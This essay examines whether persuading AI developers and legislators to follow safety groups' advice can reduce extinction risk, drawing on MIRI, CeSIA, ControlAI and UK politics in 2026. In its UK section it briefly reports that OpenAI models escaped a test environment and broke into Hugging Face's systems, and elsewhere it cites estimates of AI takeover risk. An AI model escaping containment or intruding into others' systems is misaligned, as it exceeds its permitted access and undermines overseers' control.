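# Can persuading AI developers and governments to follow a safety group's advice work as a political strategy?

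## What the strategy is and what it has to achieve

The persuasion strategy is to reduce the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by convincing developers and governments, through reasons and evidence, to adopt a safety group's recommendations. Its supporters have existential risk in mind, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They mostly expect this risk to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. So they address the frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable AI models) and the officials and legislators who could restrain those companies.

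Some safety groups ask developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. Others ask for a pause in training or releasing more capable models, and some of those want every company in the world to pause at once. A single company can start testing quickly and without anyone else's consent, whereas a worldwide pause needs the cooperation of every developer and several governments. An argument that persuades a company to test its models may therefore fail to bring about a worldwide pause.

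### Persuasion and its neighbours

Four senators might vote for the same AI bill for different reasons. The first was persuaded: she read the arguments and came to fear superintelligence. The second thinks the fears are overblown but expects to lose her seat if she votes no. She is responding to pressure, which changes what happens to a decision-maker who refuses (lost votes, money or staff, or legal liability) rather than what the decision-maker believes. The third trades his vote for the sponsor's help with a farm bill, as members of a coalition do. The fourth needed no convincing, because voters who fear superintelligence had elected her in place of someone who did not fear it.

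Advocates make these distinctions themselves. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, urges people who worry about AI to spend less effort on changing politicians' opinions and more on replacing the politicians. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, objects to bargaining. In its *Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) predicted that the usual trading of concessions would turn a law meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. It expects strong enough laws "if and only if" policymakers come to understand the danger for themselves.

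Real campaigns combine persuasion with pressure. MIRI, for example, also wants to reach the general public because elected officials like to please their constituents. An official who acts for that reason is responding to pressure. Most of what follows is therefore about how much belief can achieve by itself and how much it needs other support.

People in the field also distinguish between an inside game and an outside game. Advocates playing the inside game seek influence through jobs, private advice and relationships within companies and governments, while those playing the outside game use the press, protest, public campaigns and elections. The terms describe where advocates work, and they can use persuasion or pressure in either position. For example, an engineer who threatens to resign over a product launch is applying pressure from the inside, and someone who writes a popular book about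 extinction is trying to persuade people from the outside.

### How the safety community came to address companies and governments

The safety community is the loose network of researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from AI. For roughly its first decade, it had little to do with governments. MIRI (2024) describes its own history in its *Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly worked on building a community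 around existential risk and better reasoning, and from 2013 it focused on mathematical theory. The audience it sought was people who might do the technical work. Philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were writing about the same danger, also for a small readership.

That readership grew in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In the years that followed, people from these circles took jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies, some of them founded by people worried about AI. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, calls this the movement's historical approach. It quotes a report by the research group Social Change Lab that found most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

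This quiet approach was partly deliberate. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on the community's forum LessWrong, rated direct appeals to researchers and company leaders as difficult but worthwhile. It treated appeals to governments and the public as a fallback, because clumsy lobbying might produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes or turn the public's anger on the campaigners. The quiet approach suits what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with an accepted claim to knowledge that a policy needs. Such experts do not need mass support if officials accept that claim.

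The argument became public in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of three frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on LessWrong, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed and that nobody from Meta had.

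The Center for AI Safety had a limited aim for its *Statement on AI Risk*. It explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. It succeeded, but the statement is a single sentence and contains no recommendation. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, talked about guardrails and new institutions in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but the signatories signed only the statement. A chief executive could sign it and go on to train a larger model without breaking any commitment. Its brevity probably explains why so many people who disagree about policy signed it.

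MIRI had lost hope that technical research would solve alignment in time, and that year it found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. It cites a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. So the institute made policy and communication its main work, while conceding that such efforts were "very unlikely to save us" and only less hopeless than the alternatives. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority.

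Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought the missing piece was technical, preferably empirical, evidence written for government scientists, regulators and company decision-makers. She expected those readers to achieve more over the next one to three years than new regulation would. She and her colleagues all relied on persuasion but disagreed about whom to persuade and with what.

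Since then the balance has moved further towards advocacy. The campaign group ControlAI aims in *The Direct Institutional Plan* to inform every relevant official and convince each to take a stance, and MIRI campaigns in a similar spirit. In a February 2026 survey cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that advocates in 2023 were briefing politicians who had not yet formed opinions about AI. Now that politicians have opinions, he writes, advocates need allies and political capital as any other lobby does.

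### Six steps from advice to conduct

Before a recommendation can lower the risk, a decision-maker has to get through six steps:

1. Hear it. Time with ministers is scarce, and others want it too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society had.
2. Believe it. The official accepts that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it.
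3. Give it priority. An official can believe in a danger and still rank it below hospital waiting lists. Political scientists speak of salience, how high an issue ranks among the things a person or an electorate cares about.
4. Have the authority to act. A backbench legislator cannot pass a law alone, and the head of a company's safety team may be unable to stop a launch.
5. Adopt it in substance. The measure that emerges from the drafting still does what its authors wanted.
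6. Keep to it when it becomes costly, for instance when a rival releases a better model.

Campaigners use similar lists. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) describes ControlAI's work with lawmakers as a sequence of attention, information, persuasion and action. He calls persuasion, by which he means getting people to care, the easiest of the four, because people naturally care when they learn of a threat to everyone's life. He finds it harder to get lawmakers' attention, to inform them, and to find something useful that a single representative can do. His sequence ends at action and has no separate step for keeping to a measure once it hurts.

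Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six steps independently has a 70% chance of going well. The chance that all six go well is then 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Even if a campaign got every official to hear and believe the advice, four steps would remain, and the chance of success would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. For an even chance of overall success, each of the six steps would need about an 89% chance of going well.

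If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Those are poor odds for a pause, which a single holdout can defeat. Advice that does good even if one developer ignores it is much more likely to work, because the chance that at least four comply is about 74%.

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky reasoned in this way about a US federal programme in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' web page on their book *Implementation*, a programme needs clearance at many decision points, and its chance of success drops sharply as the number of points grows, even in near-ideal conditions. Bowen (1982) replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* that probability theory has other rules besides multiplication, and that they justify much more optimism. One of her remedies is persistence.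 If a campaign gets two independent tries at each of the six steps, its chance of passing each step rises from 70% to 91%, and its chance of passing all six rises from 12% to 57%. Whether there is time for second tries depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, and many supporters of the strategy think it is close.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they are not. An official who believes that her children may die will probably give the issue priority and keep supporting action longer once its downsides appear. A frightening accident can improve the odds at several steps at once. It may open a policy window, a short period, often after an event, when a government is ready to act on an issue. These links raise the overall probability, which would be 70% if the six steps always succeeded or failed together.

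Other links lower the probability. For example, a safety group may get a hearing only by asking for too little to make a difference. For a single decision-maker, the links that raise the probability are probably stronger, so 12% is too low on these assumptions, though nobody knows by how much.

When four of five developers hold back, the fifth has more to gain by pressing on, so the chance that all five comply is lower than the 33% it would be if each independently complied 80% of the time. Suppose instead that each would comply 80% of the time on its own but gives up as soon as any rival does. The chance of full compliance is still 33%, but partial compliance is no longer possible, because one defection leads all the others to defect. Conditional promises are meant to help with this. Protesters have asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses too, a demand that Transformer's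 *The AI safety movement needs normies* considers too hedged to draw large crowds. The other remedy is a law, which replaces five companies' decisions with one legislature's. But a law applies only within its own country, so the same problem arises between countries.

### Four grades of following advice

When people report that a company or a government "listened" to advice, they can mean any of four things. The weakest is that it quoted the advice, as when a minister repeats the warning in a speech or an executive signs a statement. The next is that it promised to follow the advice, which for a company usually means a voluntary commitment that no law enforces. The third is that it did what the advice recommends, by running the tests, paying for the safety staff or delaying the release. The strongest is that a statute, a contract or a treaty penalizes it if it stops following the advice.

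Outsiders can quickly check a quotation, but it tells them little about conduct, which is often visible only to employees. It is therefore tempting to count signatures, and readers of Alfour's essay criticized him for doing so. One reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, and argued that only the real ones require anyone to accept the underlying worldview. Alfour replied that he wants a series of publicly verifiable political actions, each harder and more important than the last. His case depends on signatures leading to those harder actions, so counting them isn't enough to support it.

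A higher grade does not always include the lower ones. A company can run careful tests without having promised to, and a binding law can go unenforced. Binding rules can also be revoked. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from AI developers, but the Trump administration rescinded it, according to Transformer.

### Where the views part

People who disagree about the strategy disagree on four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

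Alfour and Kuperman disagree about whether lawmakers fail to act because they aren't convinced of the danger. Alfour thinks most lawmakers have never heard the case. Kuperman thinks politicians will not support drastic regulation until their seats depend on it, however well anyone explains the danger.

Changing people's beliefs may not change what they do. The heads of three frontier developers signed the 2023 statement, and their companies went on to build far more capable models. Competition may have overridden their beliefs. Or they may also have believed that the technology was coming anyway and would be safer in their hands. In that case they acted on their beliefs, and an advocate would have to change that second belief.

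Developers and governments may not keep following advice after they adopt it. A company that makes a promise when it is under little pressure doesn't yet know what it will have to give up to keep it. A government that adopts a measure may lose the next election to the measure's opponents.

The safety community disagrees about what to advise. MIRI will tell an official that the major powers should shut down frontier development, while others will tell her that better testing and more support for government safety institutes come first. If she follows advice that turns out to be mistaken, the strategy will have succeeded in persuading her but may have increased the risk.

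## The case that explaining the danger to decision-makers can move them

People who expect explanation to work go about it in two ways. Some advise a few officials in private, offer measures those officials can use right away, and often don't mention extinction. Others tell every official they can reach that superintelligence could kill everyone, and ask for a public response. The two groups disagree about whether talking about extinction makes officials more or less willing to engage.

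### Advice in private

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. He estimates that about 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each written for one policymaker.

At first he held what he calls bazooka meetings, in which he delivered urgent talking points whether or not the official had any use for them, as if there would be no second meeting. He now prefers to start by making himself useful. He finds out what the official is working on that month, sends her a short note on a question that puzzles her, and introduces her to people worth knowing. This help doesn't have to relate to the risk he worries about. Weeks or months later she calls him about something closer to that risk, and by then she trusts him enough to listen. He adds that an adviser must at some point say what he really believes, or risk becoming a sycophant.

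A good memo also gives the official political cover. Saying something new is risky for her, so the adviser shows her that another official document already uses the same wording, or that voters agree. CeSIA, for example, cites a poll by the French firm OpinionWay that found nine-to-one support for "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross.

The results are small and specific. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme that began in the G7, companies publish answers to a standard list of questions about how they manage risk. CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about the threshold beyond which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. An official can accept either question without fearing superintelligence. The adviser therefore doesn't have to try to change the official's beliefs and priorities, which the plain approach requires.

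Segerie aims at ministers' advisers because there are so few of them. Perhaps three or four people in a government matter for AI policy, and they all know each other, whereas an advocate who puts off one of a parliament's hundreds of members can try the next. He would rather spend his time on advisers than on converting the French parliament, since the president dominates French policy and the EU has already legislated on AI. He accepts that legislators matter more in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act.

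Others have also attributed the safety community's influence to this kind of fit with officials' needs. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, describe a UK workshop where 13 people from universities, regulators, think tanks, civil society and business discussed why the safety community had done well with governments. The growing number of national AI safety institutes and the regular international summits suggested that it had. According to the paper, the community gave policymakers what they like to receive. It provided numbers, such as scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and recommended things that a regulator can require, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also proposed additions to existing testing standards rather than sweeping new regulation.

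This evidence is thin, because the workshop was mainly about AI systems that form long relationships with their users, and nobody there tested what had led any government to act. Pi and colleagues describe their themes as partly their own interpretation. They also acknowledge that popular fascination with existential risk may have helped attract regulators' attention, in which case people who talked openly about extinction deserve some of the credit. The explanation is still plausible for institutes and summits, because both require little from companies. It may not extend to a worldwide pause, which no one could present as an addition to an existing standard.

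Segerie concedes that private access is fragile, because it depends on who holds the job and may vanish after an election. A critic who works in the same French policy circles argued that bad private advice goes uncriticized because nobody outside sees it. And because so few officials matter, the critic said, one clumsy group can ruin access for every other group without anyone finding out. The critic also thought that advisers who depend on being trusted have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects.

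The critic also doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes associated with it. Segerie answered that he claims only what outsiders can check now or will soon be able to check, such as the changes to the Hiroshima questions. One of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, objects that officials cite only what they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the officials have influenced the adviser.

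### Officials who have never had the conversation

Segerie thinks private advisers say too little about the gravest risks. In July 2026 he argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He considers this the main reason they are not worried. The figure is his own estimate. He also runs a group that holds such conversations, and he asks readers to discount his argument accordingly.

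In that conversation he would try to get across that superintelligence is possible and may be only a few years away. He would add that the companies building it don't claim to know how to control it, that AI able to improve itself would speed everything up, and that nobody else is taking care of the problem. He sorts policymakers by how far they have come:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem.
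- Level 1: convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: actively pushing for measures against it.
- Level 3: pushing for them even at some cost, or alone.

He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. National legislatures are a little further along. He cites 40 sitting members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), and places those discussions at Level 0 or 1. He counts roughly three members at Level 3 and mentions Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require developers to submit frontier systems for evaluation before release, even though the administration of Hawley's own party was pushing in the opposite direction.

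Segerie also reports that the congressional count has risen from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. That rate doesn't match the growth over the whole period. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, which would take about 16 months at that rate, but more than three years had passed. Perhaps the rate describes a recent spurt. The count also covers only what members have said in public. One reader proposed a longer ladder with separate rungs for private and public concern, and Segerie agreed it was better.

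His other data come from written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. CeSIA searched all 1,534 for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, about a third, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one, while 32 discussed biological risk. A reader objected that people can discuss a takeover without using the word. He had an AI model read every submission, and it found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie conceded that the search for "takeover" was too narrow. He then went through 64 submissions about AI systems pursuing their own goals, also with a model's help, and found only about nine, or 0.6% of the total, that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

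Few of these organisations named extinction, though a fair number were worried about losing control. Segerie attributes the gap to self-censorship, and he knows of cases. But some organisations may think that extinction is unlikely. Most of the submissions also came from groups hoping to influence officials, so the search is better evidence of what officials hear than of what they believe.

Explaining the danger would do little good if nobody knew what to ask for, but Segerie thinks the safety community already knows enough to begin. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood Research, who says that about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would remove much of the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. Shlegeris has lost confidence that companies will have the time or desire to carry them out. Segerie also cites ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit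 that grades developers' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%.

A reader doubted that current best practices are good enough. He seems to have a point, since a company that did everything any developer now does would still score only 59%. Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he replies that audits and incident reports would at least show whether the measures were working, and that developers will not volunteer evidence that might justify restraining them.

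### What political will might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has tried to quantify how much difference political will would make. His Plan D is roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. His Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in development. Plans B and C lie between them.

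According to Segerie, Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, a reduction of about 84%. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which makes the reduction about 58% if Plan A goes almost ideally.

These numbers are one person's judgements, and no past takeovers exist to check them against. One of the two nearly tripled when it was revised. Segerie trusts them partly because Greenblatt has forecast AI capabilities well, but forecasting how much a treaty would help is a different task.

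Anyone who accepts the estimates has a reason to support advocacy even if it is unlikely to succeed. If a campaign raised the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by one percentage point, the risk of takeover would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point (0.01 × 26), or by 0.38 on the earlier figures. The benefit comes from the agreement, regardless of how campaigners bring it about, so the same calculation supports protest and electoral work just as well. Most of the officials whom advocates now brief are also far removed from negotiating such an agreement. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario Greenblatt helped write, everything depends on a deal between the United States and China by 2029.

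### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI tests explaining the danger plainly more directly than anyone else. Its staff email parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting about the risk of extinction, and ask them to support a public statement. Alfour recalls that policy experts warned against this because they thought extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can voice without seeming extreme. In February 2026 he reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign.

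The text they support, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is mild. Supporters note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the UK for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which the government had already promised. A lawmaker can therefore sign without saying that she herself expects extinction.

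A reader of Alfour's essay was unimpressed by the signatures. He counted 35 signatories in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. He looked up five of the MPs at random. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, he found nothing on AI or only remarks on topics like deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. He guessed that no MP ranked AI takeover among their five main issues. He also pointed to another motion critical of AI that 33 MPs had signed, and concluded that a few dozen signatures are not hard to get.

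Alfour replied that he had wanted to show that the experts were wrong about the Overton window, not to assess ControlAI's impact, and that the signatures were enough for that. He added that the reader had overlooked the briefings and two debates in the House of Lords that January, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. The reader answered that a count of briefings measures effort and that the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

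Each of them was right about a different claim. The campaign had shown that an advocate can talk about extinction without being thrown out of Parliament, but not yet that signatures lead to the harder actions Alfour wants. Alfour went beyond the first claim when he presented the method as plainly better than what other safety groups were doing.

ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About three staff members, who started with no contacts in December 2024, had held more than 160 meetings. Roughly 48.5% of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and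 they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

A conversion rate of nearly half is high for a cold approach, but it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. It also seems to conflict with Segerie's view that a single half-hour meeting achieves almost nothing and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Both could be right if one meeting can secure a signature but can't change what a politician works on.

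The signatures seem to come more from persuasion than from pressure. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten supporters. ControlAI gives such messages more credit, telling its readers that lawmakers back the campaign partly because they have received thousands of them from the public.

The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that has collected parliamentary support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. Zero Hour gained 246 supporters in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year, against ControlAI's 94 a year. Among MPs alone, the two groups are about level, since Zero Hour's 192 and ControlAI's 46 or so in sixteen months both come to about 35 a year. ControlAI still did well to match Zero Hour,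 because Parliament had accepted the case for climate action before Zero Hour began, while hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence. The comparison with Friends of the Earth is less favourable to the plain approach, because its Big Ask campaign won a binding climate law with around 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) put the total in March at 279 lawmakers, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence, where several safety researchers testified.

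In Britain some supporters have done much more than sign. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued publicly for a worldwide prohibition in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, warning of "engineering our own extinction" (Browne, 2026). Lake, the one MP in the reader's sample who had spoken about superintelligence, was due in November to lead what Davies (2026) describes as the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI.

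Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This request was much harder to sign than the campaign statement. If the signatories were largely the same people, most of the parliamentarians who had supported regulation were evidently willing to support a ban. The timing also helped, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

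The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support, because Parliament gives such bills so little time. ControlAI had won over a committed minority of legislators, but few of them had the authority to act.

### Whether to name extinction

Segerie has seen organisations hide their real concern because they feared losing access. Around ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They repeatedly mentioned "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. They wanted the document to help them gain access, and they worried that a senior official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which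 named the risks. CeSIA had earlier played down its own concern by taking the page on risks off its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now thinks was a mistake.

The fear has some basis. Segerie believes international institutions will limit how far a pure advocacy group can rise. He also cites Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, who reported after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and a little discrediting. Many of them see it as an American imperial idea. If so, some officials have already heard the argument and dismissed it, and hearing it again from the same kind of person may not help. Ball did change some minds in Delhi with a report. Segerie concludes that such officials need to hear the case from people independent of American companies.

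ControlAI's record is the best evidence that speaking plainly about the danger has few downsides, but it comes mostly from backbenchers and peers. Unlike ministers, they can take up an unusual cause without committing a government to anything. People in power also generally don't sign public statements. lgonza found only about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister over roughly the same period. The campaign was aimed at Parliament, so this doesn't show that ministers refused to meet. Still, the campaign offers little guidance to an adviser in Paris who has three or four people to convince and may not get a second meeting with any of them.

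Not explaining the danger to officials may also do harm. Segerie worries that officials who adopt a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it won't defend it once it becomes inconvenient. They may also prepare for the wrong danger. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos, which is exceptionally good at hacking, alarmed governments. It made the ministers' staff Segerie met take cyberattacks more seriously, though some asked him whether it was just hype. He concedes that Mythos may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risk than all the civil society groups together, but loss of control stayed off the agenda.

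How much an official needs to hear about extinction depends on the measure. Incident reporting duties and whistleblower protections are useful whether the official is worried about hackers or superintelligence, so an adviser who wins one of these without mentioning extinction has probably lost little. But an official who worries only about criminals using AI will look mainly at products on sale to the public. One who fears loss of control also needs to know how a company is using its unreleased models, and Segerie points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover such internal use. It is hard to see how an adviser could argue for a halt to superintelligence without giving the reason for it.

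Alfour also has a moral objection: he thinks people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy are being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. Before ControlAI turned to extinction, it campaigned against deepfakes, and it could not tell what that campaign had achieved. A critic on LessWrong called the campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. Whoever was right, a group that argues from a lesser worry invites suspicion about its motives, and that suspicion is most damaging to a private adviser, who depends on trust.

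Safety groups can make their case to officials without raising extinction themselves. Segerie suggests that cautious organisations invite a blunter speaker. AI Safety Connect, which holds events alongside the international summits, arranged for officials to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and some came away shaken. ControlAI adjusts its language when it drafts legislation. Mondaq reports that Sobel's bill defines superintelligence in terms of its capacity to damage national security by disabling or getting around the authorities. A legislator can vote for that definition without taking a view on extinction.

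In November 2026 the argument reached the prime minister through the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, which neither camp controls. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham took over in July, and the Financial Times thought AI was then a "largely peripheral" issue for him. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he cited a letter from the institute. Alfour had criticized the institute in February for leaving extinction out of a report on AI trends. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the conclusion he read out. The institute's officials were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, "with potentially significant consequences for harm".

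That is the plain message in civil service language, and Burnham took it seriously enough to set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI. But a cyberattack had also just forced a government department's services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". The earlier briefings and the lawmakers' letter may have made him more receptive, but nothing in the public record shows by how much. Burnham now wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails in 2027, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. They do not include the ban that the 70 lawmakers asked for.

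## The case that advice needs political power behind it

People who think advice needs power behind it would have expected the British government to turn down ControlAI's supporters. They think governments rarely act on a good argument when somebody powerful would lose by it. A ban on superintelligence would take away much of what the frontier developers' investors are paying for, so the developers will fight it, and a minister who finds the case for a ban convincing still has to overcome their opposition.

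The developers start with better access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, when the EU was settling the text of its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with industry. The count doesn't measure how much the meetings influenced officials, and the EU did pass the Act. But officials who hear from industry in about six of every seven meetings will know who is going to object to a rule and how strongly.

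### Why policy ideas need champions

Jason Green-Lowe headed the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. In a 2025 series of essays, he explained why he thought good proposals were making no progress.

Green-Lowe first argues that developers have more reason to adopt technical ideas than policy ideas. If a researcher finds an affordable way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably, developers will adopt it with little persuasion because they want reliable products. They have no such reason to welcome a rule about which models they may release. A company that releases a risky model keeps the profit and prestige while everybody shares the danger, so it may go ahead even when the world as a whole should expect to lose. Green-Lowe thinks the people involved already understand this well enough, so he concludes that more research won't change the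 situation and that somebody has to change what the companies gain and lose.

Congress could do that, but the companies would resist. The heads of technology companies are often better known and better liked than the leaders of Congress, and they employ skilled lobbyists. Green-Lowe illustrates the gap by asking his readers whether they can name the chair of the House Science Committee. A chair who took on Microsoft because some of its products seemed dangerous to experts would probably lose, unless he had a strong coalition behind him or proof of something as plain as theft from customers' bank accounts. Beating the lobbyists in a debate is therefore only the first and smallest step. Most politicians want to spend their time on bills that can pass, so an advocate also has to show them that voters, donors, committee chairs or other interest groups support the bill.

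Even without opponents, a proposal may go unread. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, or 500 hours on each. If technology is one of those areas and covers 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If 25 AI proposals are circulating, each gets one hour, or perhaps 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. A staffer who recently graduated in politics and has never written code can't judge a plan for mandatory security audits in that time. So advocates have to make themselves easy and pleasant to listen to. Green-Lowe suggests two-page handouts, vivid anecdotes, happy hours, fundraisers and lobbyists who already know the politicians.

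Much of this is still persuasion. A happy hour helps an advocate get a hearing, but legislators don't risk losing an election by skipping it. Green-Lowe comes closer to an argument about power when he says that politicians need to see a winning coalition, because a coalition affects the political consequences of their vote.

He argues that the expected value of the community's work on AI policy is something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, the quality of the ideas hardly matters. The result is what he calls orphans, proposals that experts have researched and vetted but no politician has taken up. The formula also implies that if an idea is harmful, Q is negative and more powerful advocacy does more damage.

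Green-Lowe used websites and LinkedIn pages to count the researchers and advocates at US organisations that work on AI policy, classifying staff mostly by job title. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. Some researchers also brief officials, and allowing for that lowers the original 3.6 to just under three.

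Green-Lowe thinks there should be more advocates than researchers, and he compares researchers to surveyors on a building project. A surveyor can usefully spend a year working for a thousand builders, because his work makes each of them a little more productive. If there were only two builders, he would do more good by learning carpentry. Green-Lowe says most policy research is several steps away from a law. It may help an analyst, who may help somebody draft a bill, which a lobbyist may then promote.

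The formula alone doesn't justify having a majority of advocates. If Q grows in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, a fixed number of people achieves most by splitting evenly, and a split of 3.6 to one achieves about two-thirds of that maximum. Justifying a majority of advocates also requires assuming that research runs into diminishing returns sooner than advocacy does. Green-Lowe can point to the pile of orphaned proposals as some evidence for this. But advocacy has diminishing returns too, since the tenth meeting with the same staffer probably adds less than the first.

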